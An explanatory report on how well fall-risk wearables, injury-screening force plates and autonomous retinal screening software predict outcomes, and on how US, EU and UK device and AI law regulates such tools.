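| Of 1,000 people | If 300 fall | If 100 fall |
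|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and fall | 165 | 55 |
| Not flagged, but fall | 135 | 45 |
| Flagged, but do not fall | 77 | 99 |
| Not flagged, and do not fall | 623 | 801 |
| Chance of a fall if flagged | 68% | 36% |
| Chance of a fall if not flagged | 18% | 5% |

A flag is fairly informative in the first group, where about two in three flagged people fall. In the second group, just over one in three do, although the sensor works equally well in both. This difference matters for a phone feature that people of all ages can use. Apple's health report quotes a 34-year-old user, and damaging falls are unusual at that age, so a larger share of warnings would be false.

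The absence of a flag is less informative. It lowers the estimated chance of a fall from 30% to 18%, or from 10% to 5%. A benign result from DERM, the skin cancer software, lowers the estimated risk of cancer by a much larger factor. Mou and colleagues consider wearables suitable for early screening but advise against using them alone to rule out future falls, which an unreviewed "OK" on a phone encourages people to do.

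The pooled figures are also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 0.42 to 0.67, so the sensor in the example could miss from 99 to 174 of the 300 people who fall. Results varied between studies far more than chance would explain. Follow-up ranged from three months to five years. One study had 20 participants, and another supplied nearly half of all the people in the analysis.

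Larger studies gave weaker results. In those with at least 100 participants, the AUC was 0.80 and specificity was 0.85, compared with 0.87 and 0.91 in smaller ones. Sensitivity barely differed. At the larger studies' specificity, false alarms among the 700 people who do not fall would rise from 77 to 105. Mou and colleagues think the weaker results may be a sign of overfitting, in which a model fits accidental features of the people used to build it and then does worse on anyone else.

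### Why accuracy drops under a stricter test

A developer can unintentionally inflate a model's measured accuracy. Suppose a team has 91 volunteers and dozens of features describing how each one stands. Some features will match the volunteers' history of falls purely by luck. If the team uses all 91 people to pick the best features and only then sets some aside as a test group, the test subjects' fall histories have already influenced which features were chosen. The test will therefore overstate how well the model works on new people.

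*Daily fall risk assessment for older adults using a balance sensor* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a glass plate with a camera that records the pressure under a person's feet during 30 seconds of standing still. After a peer reviewer raised concerns about overfitting, the researchers rebuilt their analysis. They divided the 91 people in their laboratory group into five parts and tested the model on each part in turn, using only the other four parts to choose features and tune the model. They then applied the finished model, without adjustment, to 291 people at a hospital.

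The best AUC was 0.71 in the laboratory and 0.68 in the hospital. The paper describes both results as lower than those in its first version but doesn't repeat the old numbers. The new figures are more trustworthy, and they compare well with the usual timed walking test, which had an AUC of 0.60 in the laboratory and 0.53 in the hospital. But the laboratory model identified people who had already fallen, and the hospital comparison used the fall risk recorded in patients' files. Only the small home study, with 12 people and two falls, followed people forward in time.

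Injury prediction models can perform much worse on new people than on their training data, as a study of US Marine officer candidates shows. In *Predictive utility of commercial grade technologies for assessing musculoskeletal injury risk*, Bird, Koltun and colleagues (2023) trained 15 models on 70% of their candidates and tested them on the remaining 30%. The random forests had an average AUC of 0.94 on the training data, which is usually considered excellent, but only 0.55 on the test data. Single decision trees, which are simpler, fell from 0.72 to 0.57. The random forests fit the training data more closely but were no better at predicting injuries in new candidates.

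That casts some doubt on another result from the pooled wearable studies. The studies that used machine learning had an AUC of 0.90, against 0.79 for the others, and Mou and colleagues call the advantage significant. But their regression table gives p-values of 0.07 for sensitivity and 0.08 for specificity, both just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Machine learning may extract more from a sensor signal, but it is also the method most likely to look better than it is when a study has 50 participants and no external validation.

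### Jumps, squats and Marine officer candidates

Sports teams and armed services want to predict a different outcome, injury in young, fit people. The tools sold for this usually test jumps and other set movements instead of walking, so their results provide little direct evidence about gait. They belong here because teams and armed services use them in the same way, with a machine producing a score in seconds that a coach or commander may act on. Bird and colleagues note that the US Congress has demanded evidence on whether force plates combined with machine learning can reduce injuries.

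Their study followed 689 candidates, 566 men and 123 women, through a ten-week course at Officer Candidates School. Before training began, each candidate made three maximal jumps on force plates from the company Sparta Science and performed lunges, squats, jumps and hops in front of eight cameras from DARI Motion. Each system uses a secret formula to combine its measurements into composite scores. During the course, 160 candidates went to the school's physical therapy department with an injury to the legs or torso.

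Three of the composite scores had a statistically significant link with injury, but their AUCs were only 0.55, 0.56 and 0.57. Sparta's newer measure places people in five risk groups, and 25% of candidates in the lowest-risk group were injured, compared with 12.5% in the highest-risk group. The highest-risk group had only 48 people, so this reversal may be due to chance, but the results provide no evidence that the risk labels are accurate.

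The researchers then tried to improve the predictions by using the detailed measurements behind the composite scores. On the test data, models using the force-plate measurements alone had an average AUC of 0.50, and those using the camera measurements alone had 0.55. Models using only age, sex and three-mile run time, which the school could have collected without buying any equipment, averaged 0.59.

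Bird and colleagues report similar results from studies of Air Force trainees. In special warfare trainees, the Sparta injury score had AUCs of 0.51 and 0.52. In a group of 1,540 trainees, each extra point on DARI's vulnerability score was associated with only a 1% increase in the odds of injury, and that study's team judged the score to have no clinical use for prediction. All the Air Force trainees were men, which is one reason the Marine study included women.

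Some other sports screens have done somewhat better. The same paper cites an AUC of 0.66 for a mix of movement and force-plate tests in elite youth soccer players, and 0.74 for a model that used training load, such as the distance a player runs. Training load is promising because a jump on the first day can't measure what happens to the body during the next ten weeks. Bird and colleagues don't reject the commercial tools, and suggest that repeated tests during training might work better than a single screen. That is plausible, but it still has to be shown in new people.

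### Why a risk factor may not predict anything useful

A score can have a real link with injury and still be almost useless for predicting it, as in the Marine data. On Sparta's injury score, where higher is better, injured candidates averaged 55.5 and uninjured candidates 56.7, but scores within each group typically varied by about five points in either direction. The two groups therefore overlap almost completely, and a candidate with a score of 56 could easily belong to either.

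If both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, the AUC depends only on the gap between the averages:

AUC = Φ(d / √2)

Here d is the gap divided by the standard deviation, and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. With d at 1.2 / 5.0, or 0.24, the formula gives an AUC of 0.57, which is what the researchers measured. For an AUC of 0.90, the averages would have to differ by about nine points instead of 1.2.

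Statistical significance is evidence that the gap between the two groups is not zero, but it doesn't measure how large the gap is. With 689 people, even a small gap can be statistically significant. Testing ten times as many candidates would make the result more significant, but the two groups would overlap just as much, and the prediction for any one candidate would be no better.

Delbaere, Ambrens and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Health Interventions for Falls Prevention in Older People*, conclude from earlier research that the way older people walk in daily life consistently predicts falls, often better than traditional clinical measures. They also say that the algorithms need external validation across populations and devices, and that wearables should complement a clinical assessment. These conclusions are compatible because a feature such as gait variability may be a dependable risk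 factor in a population but only a weak predictor for one person. That person's next fall may depend on a loose rug or a new sleeping pill.

### The makers' reply

Some companies answer that they never promised to predict injuries. VALD, which sells testing equipment to sports and health professionals but did not make the tools in the Marine study, has published a statement calling injury prediction "the holy grail of sports medicine" and saying the field is a long way from achieving it. VALD recommends that practitioners combine its data with other information about a person to estimate injury risk and design training to reduce that risk. It also says that rival companies often confuse association with prediction.

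Much of this is fair, because a good measurement can be useful even if it doesn't predict injury. A physical therapist who finds that an athlete's left leg is much weaker than the right can use the result to plan exercises, then repeat the test to see whether the leg has improved. The user in Apple's health report did something similar when he watched his steadiness recover after a back injury.

The reply that a tool only informs training is weaker when the product also gives a risk rating. An estimate of one athlete's injury risk is a prediction, even if the maker calls it guidance, and it can be well or badly calibrated. Not every maker avoided claiming to predict injury. Bird and colleagues describe two of Sparta's scores as the output of algorithms trained to predict musculoskeletal injury. The reply also assumes that a trained person receives the result. A team manager who sees a red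 label next to an athlete's name may not read it as training guidance.

Prediction can be accurate without knowledge of causes, so VALD goes too far in saying otherwise. A falling barometer, for example, predicts a storm without causing it. Causes matter for prevention, because changing a feature that merely accompanies an injury won't stop the injury. A gait tool that advises people to take longer steps would need evidence that longer steps reduce falls, as well as evidence that short steps precede them.

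### When advice is cheap, and when it isn't

How much a weak prediction matters depends on the action it prompts. Walking Steadiness recommends exercises, and there is decent evidence that exercise programs of this general kind reduce falls. In their review, Delbaere and colleagues describe a trial of a balance-training app called StandingTall in 503 people aged 70 or over, where the rate of falls dropped by 16% over two years. In a trial of a stepping game with 769 people, the rate dropped by 26% over one year. These programs asked for about two hours of exercise a week, which is far more than reading a phone notification. No other digital technology in the review, including wearable monitoring, had reduced falls in a trial large enough to be conclusive.

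If the advice is safe and helps most older people, a false alarm does little harm, but there is also little reason to use a score, since an app could recommend balance exercises to every older user without missing anyone. A score is worth using if it prompts people to act who would otherwise do nothing, or if help is scarce and someone must decide who gets it first.

NICE, the body that recommended DERM, followed similar logic for hospitals. Its 2013 guideline on falls told staff not to use risk prediction tools to predict which inpatients would fall. Staff were to regard all inpatients aged 65 or over as at risk, along with those aged 50 to 64 whom a clinician judged to be at higher risk because of an underlying condition. They would then look for treatable problems, such as poor eyesight or unsuitable medication. The tools were mainly checklists, not motion sensors. NICE replaced the guideline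 in 2025, so hospitals' current obligations are in the newer text. The 2013 approach remains a serious alternative to better prediction, because patients can't lose care over a tool's "low risk" label if no tool has labeled them.

### What a wrong score can do

The accuracy studies above compared scores with falls, injuries or clinical ratings. They did not track what people did after receiving a score, so they can't show how often a wrong score causes harm. The possible harms have to be inferred from the error rates and from what is known about falls.

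The tool can falsely reassure the people it misses. AppleInsider's *How to enable Walking Steadiness notifications in iOS 15* says that an OK result means no increased risk of falling in the next 12 months. In the example with 300 falls, that could be true of the people without a flag, whose risk is 18% against an average of 30%, but nearly one in five of them would still fall. Someone who has stumbled twice this month and sees "OK" may decide not to mention it to a doctor, who would have asked about medication, eyesight and dizziness. The phone's walking measurements include none of these.

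False alarms can lead people to restrict their activity needlessly. It is well documented that older people who worry about falling often avoid activity, lose strength and balance, and then fall more, as Delbaere and colleagues and Mou and colleagues describe. No one has tested whether a phone warning sets this off. If it does, a steady walker who gets a false alarm and stops going out could eventually fall as a result, and the prediction would be recorded as correct. Families or care homes might also restrict people, for instance by discouraging them from walking alone. In a clinic, a professional could at least explain that the sensible response to a high score is usually more exercise.

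The danger for athletes, recruits and workers is that someone else acts on their score. Nobody in the Marine study lost a place because of a result. But if the school had turned away all 48 candidates in Sparta's highest-risk group, it would have rejected 42 people who went through the ten weeks without a leg or torso injury, and prevented only 6 of the 160 injuries. The rejected candidates could not have proved the score wrong, because they would never have started the training.

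## Which of these tools need a regulator's approval?

A prediction tool needs a regulator's approval only if the law counts it as a medical device, which depends mainly on what its maker says it is for. A phone app that counts steps to encourage exercise is usually not a device. The same app could become one if its maker advertised it as a test for Parkinson's disease, even if its code stayed the same.

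Lawyers call this the intended use, or in Europe the intended purpose. US law defines a device as a product intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease or other conditions, or to affect the structure or function of the body. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), usually called the Medical Device Regulation, has a similar definition that also covers the "prediction" and "prognosis" of disease. The older British definition mentions neither. Regulators in all three places consider advertising as well as the formal statement of purpose, so a company can't safely rely on a disclaimer if its advertisements promise a diagnosis.

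The EU definition of a medical device includes predicting disease, but for injury it lists only diagnosis, monitoring, treatment, alleviation and compensation. A company whose gait software predicts that a healthy runner will tear a ligament could therefore argue that the software is not a medical device. A regulator could reply that the software investigates a physiological process, which the definition also covers.

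The US and the EU both sort medical devices into classes by risk, and makers of the lowest-risk devices can often sell them without an outside review. Whether a tool needs an outside review therefore depends on whether it is a device and, if so, which class it belongs to.

### The American exemption for decision support

In December 2016 the US Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which removed several kinds of software from the definition of a device. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA officials, list five. They include administrative software, which probably covers the missed-appointment model described earlier, and some software that helps clinicians make decisions. Decision support software is exempt only if it meets all four of these conditions:

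1. It does not take in or analyze medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or signals and patterns from sensors and similar systems.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It gives a health professional recommendations, or support for them, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the professional need not rely mainly on the software when deciding about a patient.

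In the United States, software that analyzes medical images or signals is a device, even if a doctor carefully reviews its results. This covers many tools, including software that reads chest X-rays or photos of moles or retinas, and software that analyzes the signal from a motion sensor to assess a patient's risk of falling.

The distinction between a signal and ordinary medical information can be fine. The FDA's guidance on the exemption, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), classifies a single blood glucose result as medical information but the readings of a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern. In another of its examples, software can qualify for the exemption if it uses the age and average daily steps of a patient with chronic lung disease to suggest follow-up options to a professional. By analogy, a program that takes a patient's average walking speed from the medical record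 might qualify, while one that calculates the speed from raw sensor data would not, even though both could make the same prediction.

Software must do more than display a score to meet the condition on independent review. The FDA recommends that developers identify the intended users and patients, list the inputs, and explain in plain language how they built and tested the software. The software should also show the professional anything unusual in the individual case, such as missing data. In one of the agency's examples, software suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The decision is not urgent, and the developer trained the software on 100,000 cases from ten sites. It is still a device because the professional can't tell which information it took from the record, whether the training and test data were independent, or which variables influenced the result.

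Urgency can also rule out the exemption, since a clinician who must act immediately has no time to review the software's output. In nonbinding guidance, the FDA counts software as a device if it analyzes a patient's information to detect a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and sends an alert. Epic's sepsis model closely resembles this example, though the FDA doesn't name a product.

### Why unchecked use fits the exemption badly

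The exemption depends on the idea that a professional can catch the software's mistakes. A tool designed to work alone lacks that protection, so it should not qualify. McNair and Price (2019) drew the same distinction in *Health Care Artificial Intelligence* between software that replaces a professional's role in a decision and software that only informs the professional.

The answer is less clear when a tool meets all four conditions at the time of sale but a hospital uses it without review. The earlier protocol that assigns bedside attendants by fall-risk score alone could be an example. Suppose the seller designed the calculator to use age, medication and past falls, and to explain each result on a second screen, which nobody at the hospital opens. The legal condition depends on what the seller intends the software to make possible, and that hasn't changed. The calculator is probably still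 exempt, so no regulator has examined it, and no clinician checks its predictions.

The largest gap in the American test is that it requires software to enable a review but does not require anyone to carry one out. The FDA could respond if the company itself advertised the software for use without review, because that would show a different intended use. Congress also allowed the government to bring exempt software back under device law if the software is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. That power requires a formal order after notice and public comment, so it is a slow way to deal with one hospital's protocol.

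Another weakness is that professionals can't review the basis of a recommendation when the software makes none, as happens for patients with low scores. The FDA recognizes this danger and counts failing to act because no prompt appeared as a form of automation bias. But its advice is about the information that should accompany a recommendation, which does little for patients who don't get one.

### What changed in January 2026

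The FDA's previous guidance, from 2022, interpreted the exemption more narrowly. It excluded risk scores for a specific disease, even when a clinician had plenty of time to review them. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that the agency had added conditions with no basis in the statute.

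The FDA issued a new version on January 6, 2026, and reissued it on January 29 with a minor correction. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the agency did not seek public comment first, which they call unusual for changes of this size. Commissioner Makary said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

The most important change is that the FDA does not intend to enforce device law against software that gives only one answer, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets every other condition. The FDA still believes that a specific output or directive does not count as supporting a recommendation, so such software is still legally a device, and the agency could later change its policy.

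Several of the agency's examples depend on how soon the clinician must act. The new policy covers software that predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but not if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. It also covers software that recommends a care pathway for chronic back pain, but not for back pain after an injury that may need immediate treatment. Faruq and Deoras explain that the agency no longer considers urgency in its condition on recommendations, but still considers it when judging whether a professional can independently review the result.

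Urgency is a reasonable test of whether a review is possible but a poor test of whether one will happen, because a hospital can leave a one-year prediction unreviewed as easily as a one-day prediction. The change also gives gait tools only limited help. A 12-month fall prediction leaves plenty of time for review, but software that calculates it from a medical sensor's signal still fails the ban on signals.

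### Wellness products

Makers of gait tools can also avoid device regulation through the Cures Act's exclusion for software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing, treating or preventing a disease or condition. FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), also issued on January 6, adds that the agency does not intend to enforce device law against other low-risk wellness products. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* says the new version somewhat expands the range of products that may qualify and adds criteria for wearables that estimate measurements such as blood pressure.

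The maker of a wellness product can make two kinds of claims. It can say the product improves general health, such as fitness, coordination or mobility, without mentioning any disease. It can also link a healthy habit to a chronic disease if doctors generally accept the link and the wording is cautious, such as saying that exercise "may help reduce the risk" of high blood pressure. The product must also be low risk, so it can't pierce the skin, be an implant, or use a technology such as a laser that could hurt someone unless specific controls are in place.

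This idea of risk mostly concerns physical harm. In one example, the FDA acknowledges that an app that records workouts may be inaccurate, but considers it low risk because its maker makes no claims about disease. That is sensible for a workout log, but less so for a score that an employer uses to decide who can work. The agency also warns that coverage by the wellness policy does not establish that a product is safe or effective.

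A wellness product may tell users that seeing a health professional could be helpful, but the notice must not name a disease, call a result abnormal or recommend treatment. The FDA excludes products meant for medical screening or monitoring from the wellness category. Apple's Walking Steadiness could be argued either way. Its notification names no disease and recommends exercise, which supports treating it as a wellness product. But a warning about falls in the next 12 months looks more like screening than a step count does, and none of the FDA's examples involves falls.

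The 2026 policy also requires makers to validate any values that resemble clinical measurements, so the maker of a wristband that displays blood pressure must validate those readings. A company's own "steadiness" rating may not resemble any clinical measurement, so this requirement may not apply to it. McNair and Price note that the Federal Trade Commission can still act against misleading health claims, whether or not the product is a device.

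### Europe's software rule

The EU has no direct equivalent of the American exemption. Its Medical Device Regulation excludes software for lifestyle and well-being, but software with a medical purpose is generally a device even if a doctor reviews every result. Under Rule 11, the software's risk class depends on how much harm a decision based on it could cause.

| Software | Class under Rule 11 |
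|---|---|
| Informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment | IIa |
| The same, if a decision could cause serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery | IIb |
| The same, if a decision could cause death or irreversible deterioration | III |
| Monitors processes in the body | IIa, or IIb for vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger |
| All other medical software | I |

Makers of class I software can usually declare compliance themselves. For class IIa and above, a notified body (an independent organization that governments authorize to assess products) must review the software first. Rule 11 leaves room for judgment. ChestLink, the program that signs off normal chest X-rays, has a class IIb certificate, although a missed cancer could also lead to death. The rule does not mention per-case review, so a program's class need not change when a clinic stops checking its results.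 Removing the check could still affect the class indirectly, by making serious harm more likely.

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a wider revision of device law to reduce the burden on manufacturers (European Parliament, 2025). The proposal would put software in class I unless it met one of several exceptions, according to *MedCon Don't change course based on proposed MDR IVDR reforms* (2026) from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Most medical software on the market is now in class IIa or above. The Commission wants classes to match clinical risk more closely and to keep software with little effect on patients out of high classes (RAPS, *EU Commission MDR/IVDR includes changes to medical*, 2026).

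The class also affects a tool's status under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. A device that uses AI is "high-risk" if a notified body must assess it, which for most software means class IIa or above. Moving a program to class I would therefore remove the outside review and, in most cases, the high-risk status. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, describe the two laws as complementary. Device certification covers safety and performance, while the AI Act adds requirements on matters such as transparency, bias and human oversight.

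An AI system that isn't a medical device can also be high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III of the AI Act. These uses include emergency patient triage, decisions about access to public health services, and decisions about hiring or managing workers. Dennstädt and colleagues put appointment scheduling in the minimal-risk group, which seems too simple for a model used to double-book patients predicted to miss their appointments.

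### The new AI Act dates

The high-risk rules were originally due to start applying in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It came into force on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The dates now in force, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) lists them in its October 2026 update, are:

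- **December 2, 2027**, for the high-risk uses in Annex III.
- **August 2, 2028**, for high-risk AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices.

The delay is partly because the technical standards weren't ready. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. Device law still applies to diagnostic software in the meantime.

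The medical device industry wanted more than a delay. The Commission had proposed that most AI Act requirements no longer apply directly to medical devices, but the Parliament and the member states rejected this in May 2026 (Gleiss Lutz, *Healthcare and Life Sciences*). In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), the trade association MedTech Europe complained that industrial AI had won an exemption after pressure from Germany and medical devices had not. It wanted companies to meet the AI requirements through device law alone. Taylor Wessing expects the argument about overlapping rules to continue in the revision of device law (*Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, 2026).

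### Britain's older rules

Great Britain still uses the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which follow older EU directives and contain no equivalent of Rule 11. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) treats software as a device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. Apps that only track fitness or lifestyle normally fall outside the rules. Some software that would need a notified body's review in the EU can be class I in Britain, which means the maker registers it with the MHRA and declares that it complies.

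The UK government has planned since 2022 to move more software into higher risk classes. The MHRA also accepts devices with European certification, in many cases until June 2030, and said in 2025 that it would consult on accepting them indefinitely. Northern Ireland follows EU device law. Britain has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act, but in September 2025 the MHRA launched a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in health care.

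### Models that hospitals build for themselves

Device law mainly regulates companies that sell products, so the position of models that hospitals build for their own patients is less certain. Under a specific EU exemption, a hospital can make and use its own device without a notified body if the device meets the basic safety requirements and the hospital has a quality system, publishes a declaration and reviews its experience with the device. The hospital must also justify why no equivalent product on the market would meet its patients' needs, and it can't transfer the device to another organization. Since no notified body is involved, such a model probably isn't high-risk under the AI Act unless its use appears in Annex III. In Great Britain, a device that a hospital makes and uses itself is generally outside the rules for products on the market.

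American law is less clear. McNair and Price suggest that some AI systems built in university hospitals may be services for those hospitals' patients rather than commercial products, much like tests that a laboratory develops for its own use. In March 2025, a federal court in Texas struck down an FDA rule that would have regulated such tests as devices. The decision did not concern AI, but a hospital could make a similar argument about its own software.

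Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner now at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wants Congress to create a separate regulatory framework for AI models that academic medical centers develop and use. He argues that the law should neither regulate these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* (2026) describes his proposal, which appeared in *JAMA Health Forum*. Three experts RAPS interviewed supported it.

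There is a good case for treating hospital-built models differently. The sepsis studies found that the same model needed very different thresholds at different hospitals, and a hospital that builds its own model can fit it to its own patients. It can also compare predictions with later diagnoses in its own records, which an outside company often can't do. But the hospital would be judging its own work, possibly after promising savings from it. A separate framework would need an outside check on that judgment and a clear rule for when an academic center shares its model with a smaller hospital that lacks the staff to test it.

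### One gait algorithm in four settings

Suppose a company has an algorithm that calculates a risk score from a motion sensor worn at the waist. It sells the algorithm as four products, all with the same code and threshold. The table shows each product's likely status, assuming the company keeps to the stated claim.

| Setting and claim | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
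| **Phone:** tracks steadiness and encourages exercise | Wellness product | Not a device | Not a device |
| **Physiotherapy clinic:** helps diagnose balance disorders and guide treatment | Device | Device, class IIa or higher; high-risk AI rules from August 2028 | Device, possibly class I |
| **Professional team:** monitors movement and fitness | Wellness product | Not a device; high-risk AI rules from December 2027 if meant for decisions about players' work | Not a device |
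| **Military intake:** rates physical readiness for training | Probably not a device | Probably not a device; outside the AI Act if exclusively military | Probably not a device |

In the United States, the clinic's version is a device because it analyzes a sensor signal for a medical purpose, even though physical therapists count as health professionals. The team's version resembles the FDA's example of a wearable for elite athletes, which qualifies as a wellness product if its maker limits it to fitness and validates its measurements. If the company told teams that the score predicted knee injuries, its wellness status would be much harder to defend. The armed forces' version could also become a device if military doctors were meant to use it to detect medical conditions.

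One person could be scored by all four versions. A professional rugby player, for example, might carry the phone, see a physiotherapist about a sore knee and apply to join the army. If the algorithm mistakes her careful walk for a steady one, she will get the same falsely reassuring score each time. She may ignore the pain because of the score on her phone, her team may play her, and the army may send her on a long march. The physiotherapist, however, can examine the knee and disregard the score.

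The clinic is also the only one of the four settings where device law clearly applies, because that law focuses on medical claims. As a result, the version that a trained person is most likely to check also faces the strictest rules. To change that, regulators would have to consider what people do with a score as well as what its seller claims. The AI Act does this to some extent for the team, because its employment rules can apply to software that makes no medical claim, but it does not do so for the army.

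## What must be shown before a model may act alone?

In April 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, a program that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy and gives a result that no clinician has to interpret. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI system the agency had authorized in any field of medicine. Its developer, IDx (now Digital Diagnostics), had to prove that the program was accurate in the kind of clinic that would use it, but not that using it prevented blindness.

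The test takes place in a primary care office, where a staff member photographs each eye twice and sends the images to the company's server. If the images are good enough, the program returns one of two results, according to Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy*. Either the patient has more than mild retinopathy and should see an eye specialist, or the patient doesn't and should come back in 12 months.

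No similar device was on the American market, so US law put IDx's program in class III by default. Class III is the highest risk class and normally requires the most demanding form of approval. The De Novo route lets the maker of a new device with low or moderate risk ask for a lower class. If the FDA agrees, it creates a category for the device and sets rules that later devices in the category must also meet. IDx applied in January 2018 and the FDA put the program in class II three months later, according to *IDx-DR*, a copy of the agency's decision summary from the consultancy Innolitics.

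### The trial behind the decision

The FDA relied mainly on one study, described in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). The researchers enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites in the United States. The sites' own staff, none of whom had photographed an eye before, took the photographs after four hours of training. Partway through, the researchers began seeking out people with poorly controlled blood sugar so that the trial would include enough cases of disease.

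To establish who had retinopathy, certified photographers took a second set of images that covered more than twice as much of the retina as the first, along with a scan of its layers. Three experts at a reading center in Wisconsin graded the photographs by majority vote without knowing the program's results.

This was a hard test because the experts had better images than the program did. Sensitivity in the clinics was 87%. An almost identical version of the program had earlier reached 97% in a laboratory study, where the experts graded the same images that the program saw. An accuracy figure can therefore mislead if it comes without a description of the reference standard, meaning the method used to decide who has the disease.

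The program and the experts both produced a result for 819 people:

| Program's result | Disease | No disease |
|---|---|---|
| More than mild retinopathy | 173 | 65 |
| Negative | 25 | 556 |

The observed sensitivity was 87.4% and the specificity 89.5%. After a statistical adjustment for how the team recruited patients, they were 87.2% and 90.7%. Of the 581 people with a negative result, 25 had the disease, or about 1 in 23. Most of the missed cases were milder. The program detected 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease, but it missed 3 of the 19 whose scans showed swelling at the center of the retina.

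Abràmoff and colleagues set their targets in advance, in consultation with the FDA. To succeed, the trial had to rule out a sensitivity of 75% or less and a specificity of 77.5% or less. They also set higher goals of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity. They write that the program exceeded these goals, but for sensitivity only the best estimate did. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below 85%. The trial therefore provides strong evidence that the program catches more than 75% of cases, but weaker evidence that it catches more than 85%.

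The table excludes 33 people whose images were too poor for the program to give a result, ten of whom had the disease. It also excludes 40 people who had no complete expert grading. In the worst case, where the program was wrong about all 40, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

IDx paid for the trial, and Abràmoff was a shareholder, director and employee of the company. To limit the company's influence, an outside firm locked the program before the trial and withheld the results from IDx until the end. Few commercial gait or movement tools have been tested this strictly. The closest comparison is the study of Marine officer candidates, which also followed the intended kind of user prospectively. The commercial scores in that study did little better than guessing.

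The trial did not compare the program with a doctor examining the same patients. Abràmoff and colleagues cite older studies in which ophthalmologists caught 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same grading standard, but those studies involved different patients. Comparing the program with no examination may be more relevant, since fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as guidelines recommend.

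### The conditions the FDA attached

The rules for a De Novo category are called special controls. For retinal diagnostic software, a maker must:

- document the software, its possible hazards and its protection against cyberattacks;
- report sensitivity, specificity and predictive values under the expected conditions of use, with confidence intervals;
- measure how much results vary between operators and cameras;
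- train operators and test whether the training works;
- define in advance which changes to the software could significantly affect safety or effectiveness;
- warn users about the limits of the result, including that it is only a screening diagnosis and that follow-up care is critical.

These rules require a maker to measure accuracy, but they set no minimum and don't require the maker to keep measuring it after release. General device law requires makers to report serious harm that they learn about, but they are unlikely to learn of a missed case of retinopathy.

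In the decision summary that Innolitics reproduces, the FDA gives two reasons why missed cases are an acceptable risk. Retinopathy progresses slowly, so a later screening may catch what the first one missed. Patients should also keep seeing an eye specialist as usual, and the specialist will find the disease in some of those with false negative results.

The first reason is sound only if the disease gets worse between tests. When operators photographed 24 people ten times each, 23 of them got the same result every time. A patient whose mild signs the program misses this year will therefore probably get another negative result next year if nothing has changed. Without progression, two rounds would probably miss more than the 1.6% of cases (0.126 × 0.126) expected if the screenings were independent. Progression helps because the program caught every patient above the mildest grade that counted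 as disease in the trial's photographs.

The second reason is weaker. The case for putting the program in primary care is that many patients don't see an eye specialist each year, so the FDA can't rely on that yearly visit to protect them. A patient who has just had a negative result may feel even less need to go.

### What happened in ordinary clinics

Autonomous screening does get more people examined. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, a randomized trial of 164 people aged 8 to 21, everyone offered an autonomous AI exam at their diabetes clinic completed one. In the control group, which got a referral and education, 22% had an eye exam within six months. A result of 100% is less surprising when the exam takes place during a visit that the patient is already making. The next step was harder, and 9 of the 25 patients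 with abnormal results did not go on to see an eye specialist. (The FDA's 2018 authorization covered only adults.)

The gain was smaller across a whole health system. *Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity* covers more than 17,000 adults at Johns Hopkins Medicine. Between 2019 and 2021, the share of patients who had the recommended yearly test rose by 7.6 percentage points more at clinics that adopted autonomous AI than at clinics that did not. Among Black patients, it rose by 12.2 points at the clinics with AI and fell slightly at the others. The clinics weren't chosen at random, so other differences between them may explain part of the gain. LSHTM's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026) reports that people who had AI-supported screening were almost twice as likely to attend specialist follow-up.

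The main problem in practice has been photographs that IDx-DR can't read. Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, tried it on 875 inpatients at a German diabetes hospital. Only 63.4% got a result. IDx-DR rejected the images of 26.1%, and staff couldn't get a full set of images from the other 10.5%. Chen, Chan and Chan (2026), in *Clinical setting-dependent diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence*, list an American program in which IDx-DR working alone could not grade a similar share of exams, 36.5%.

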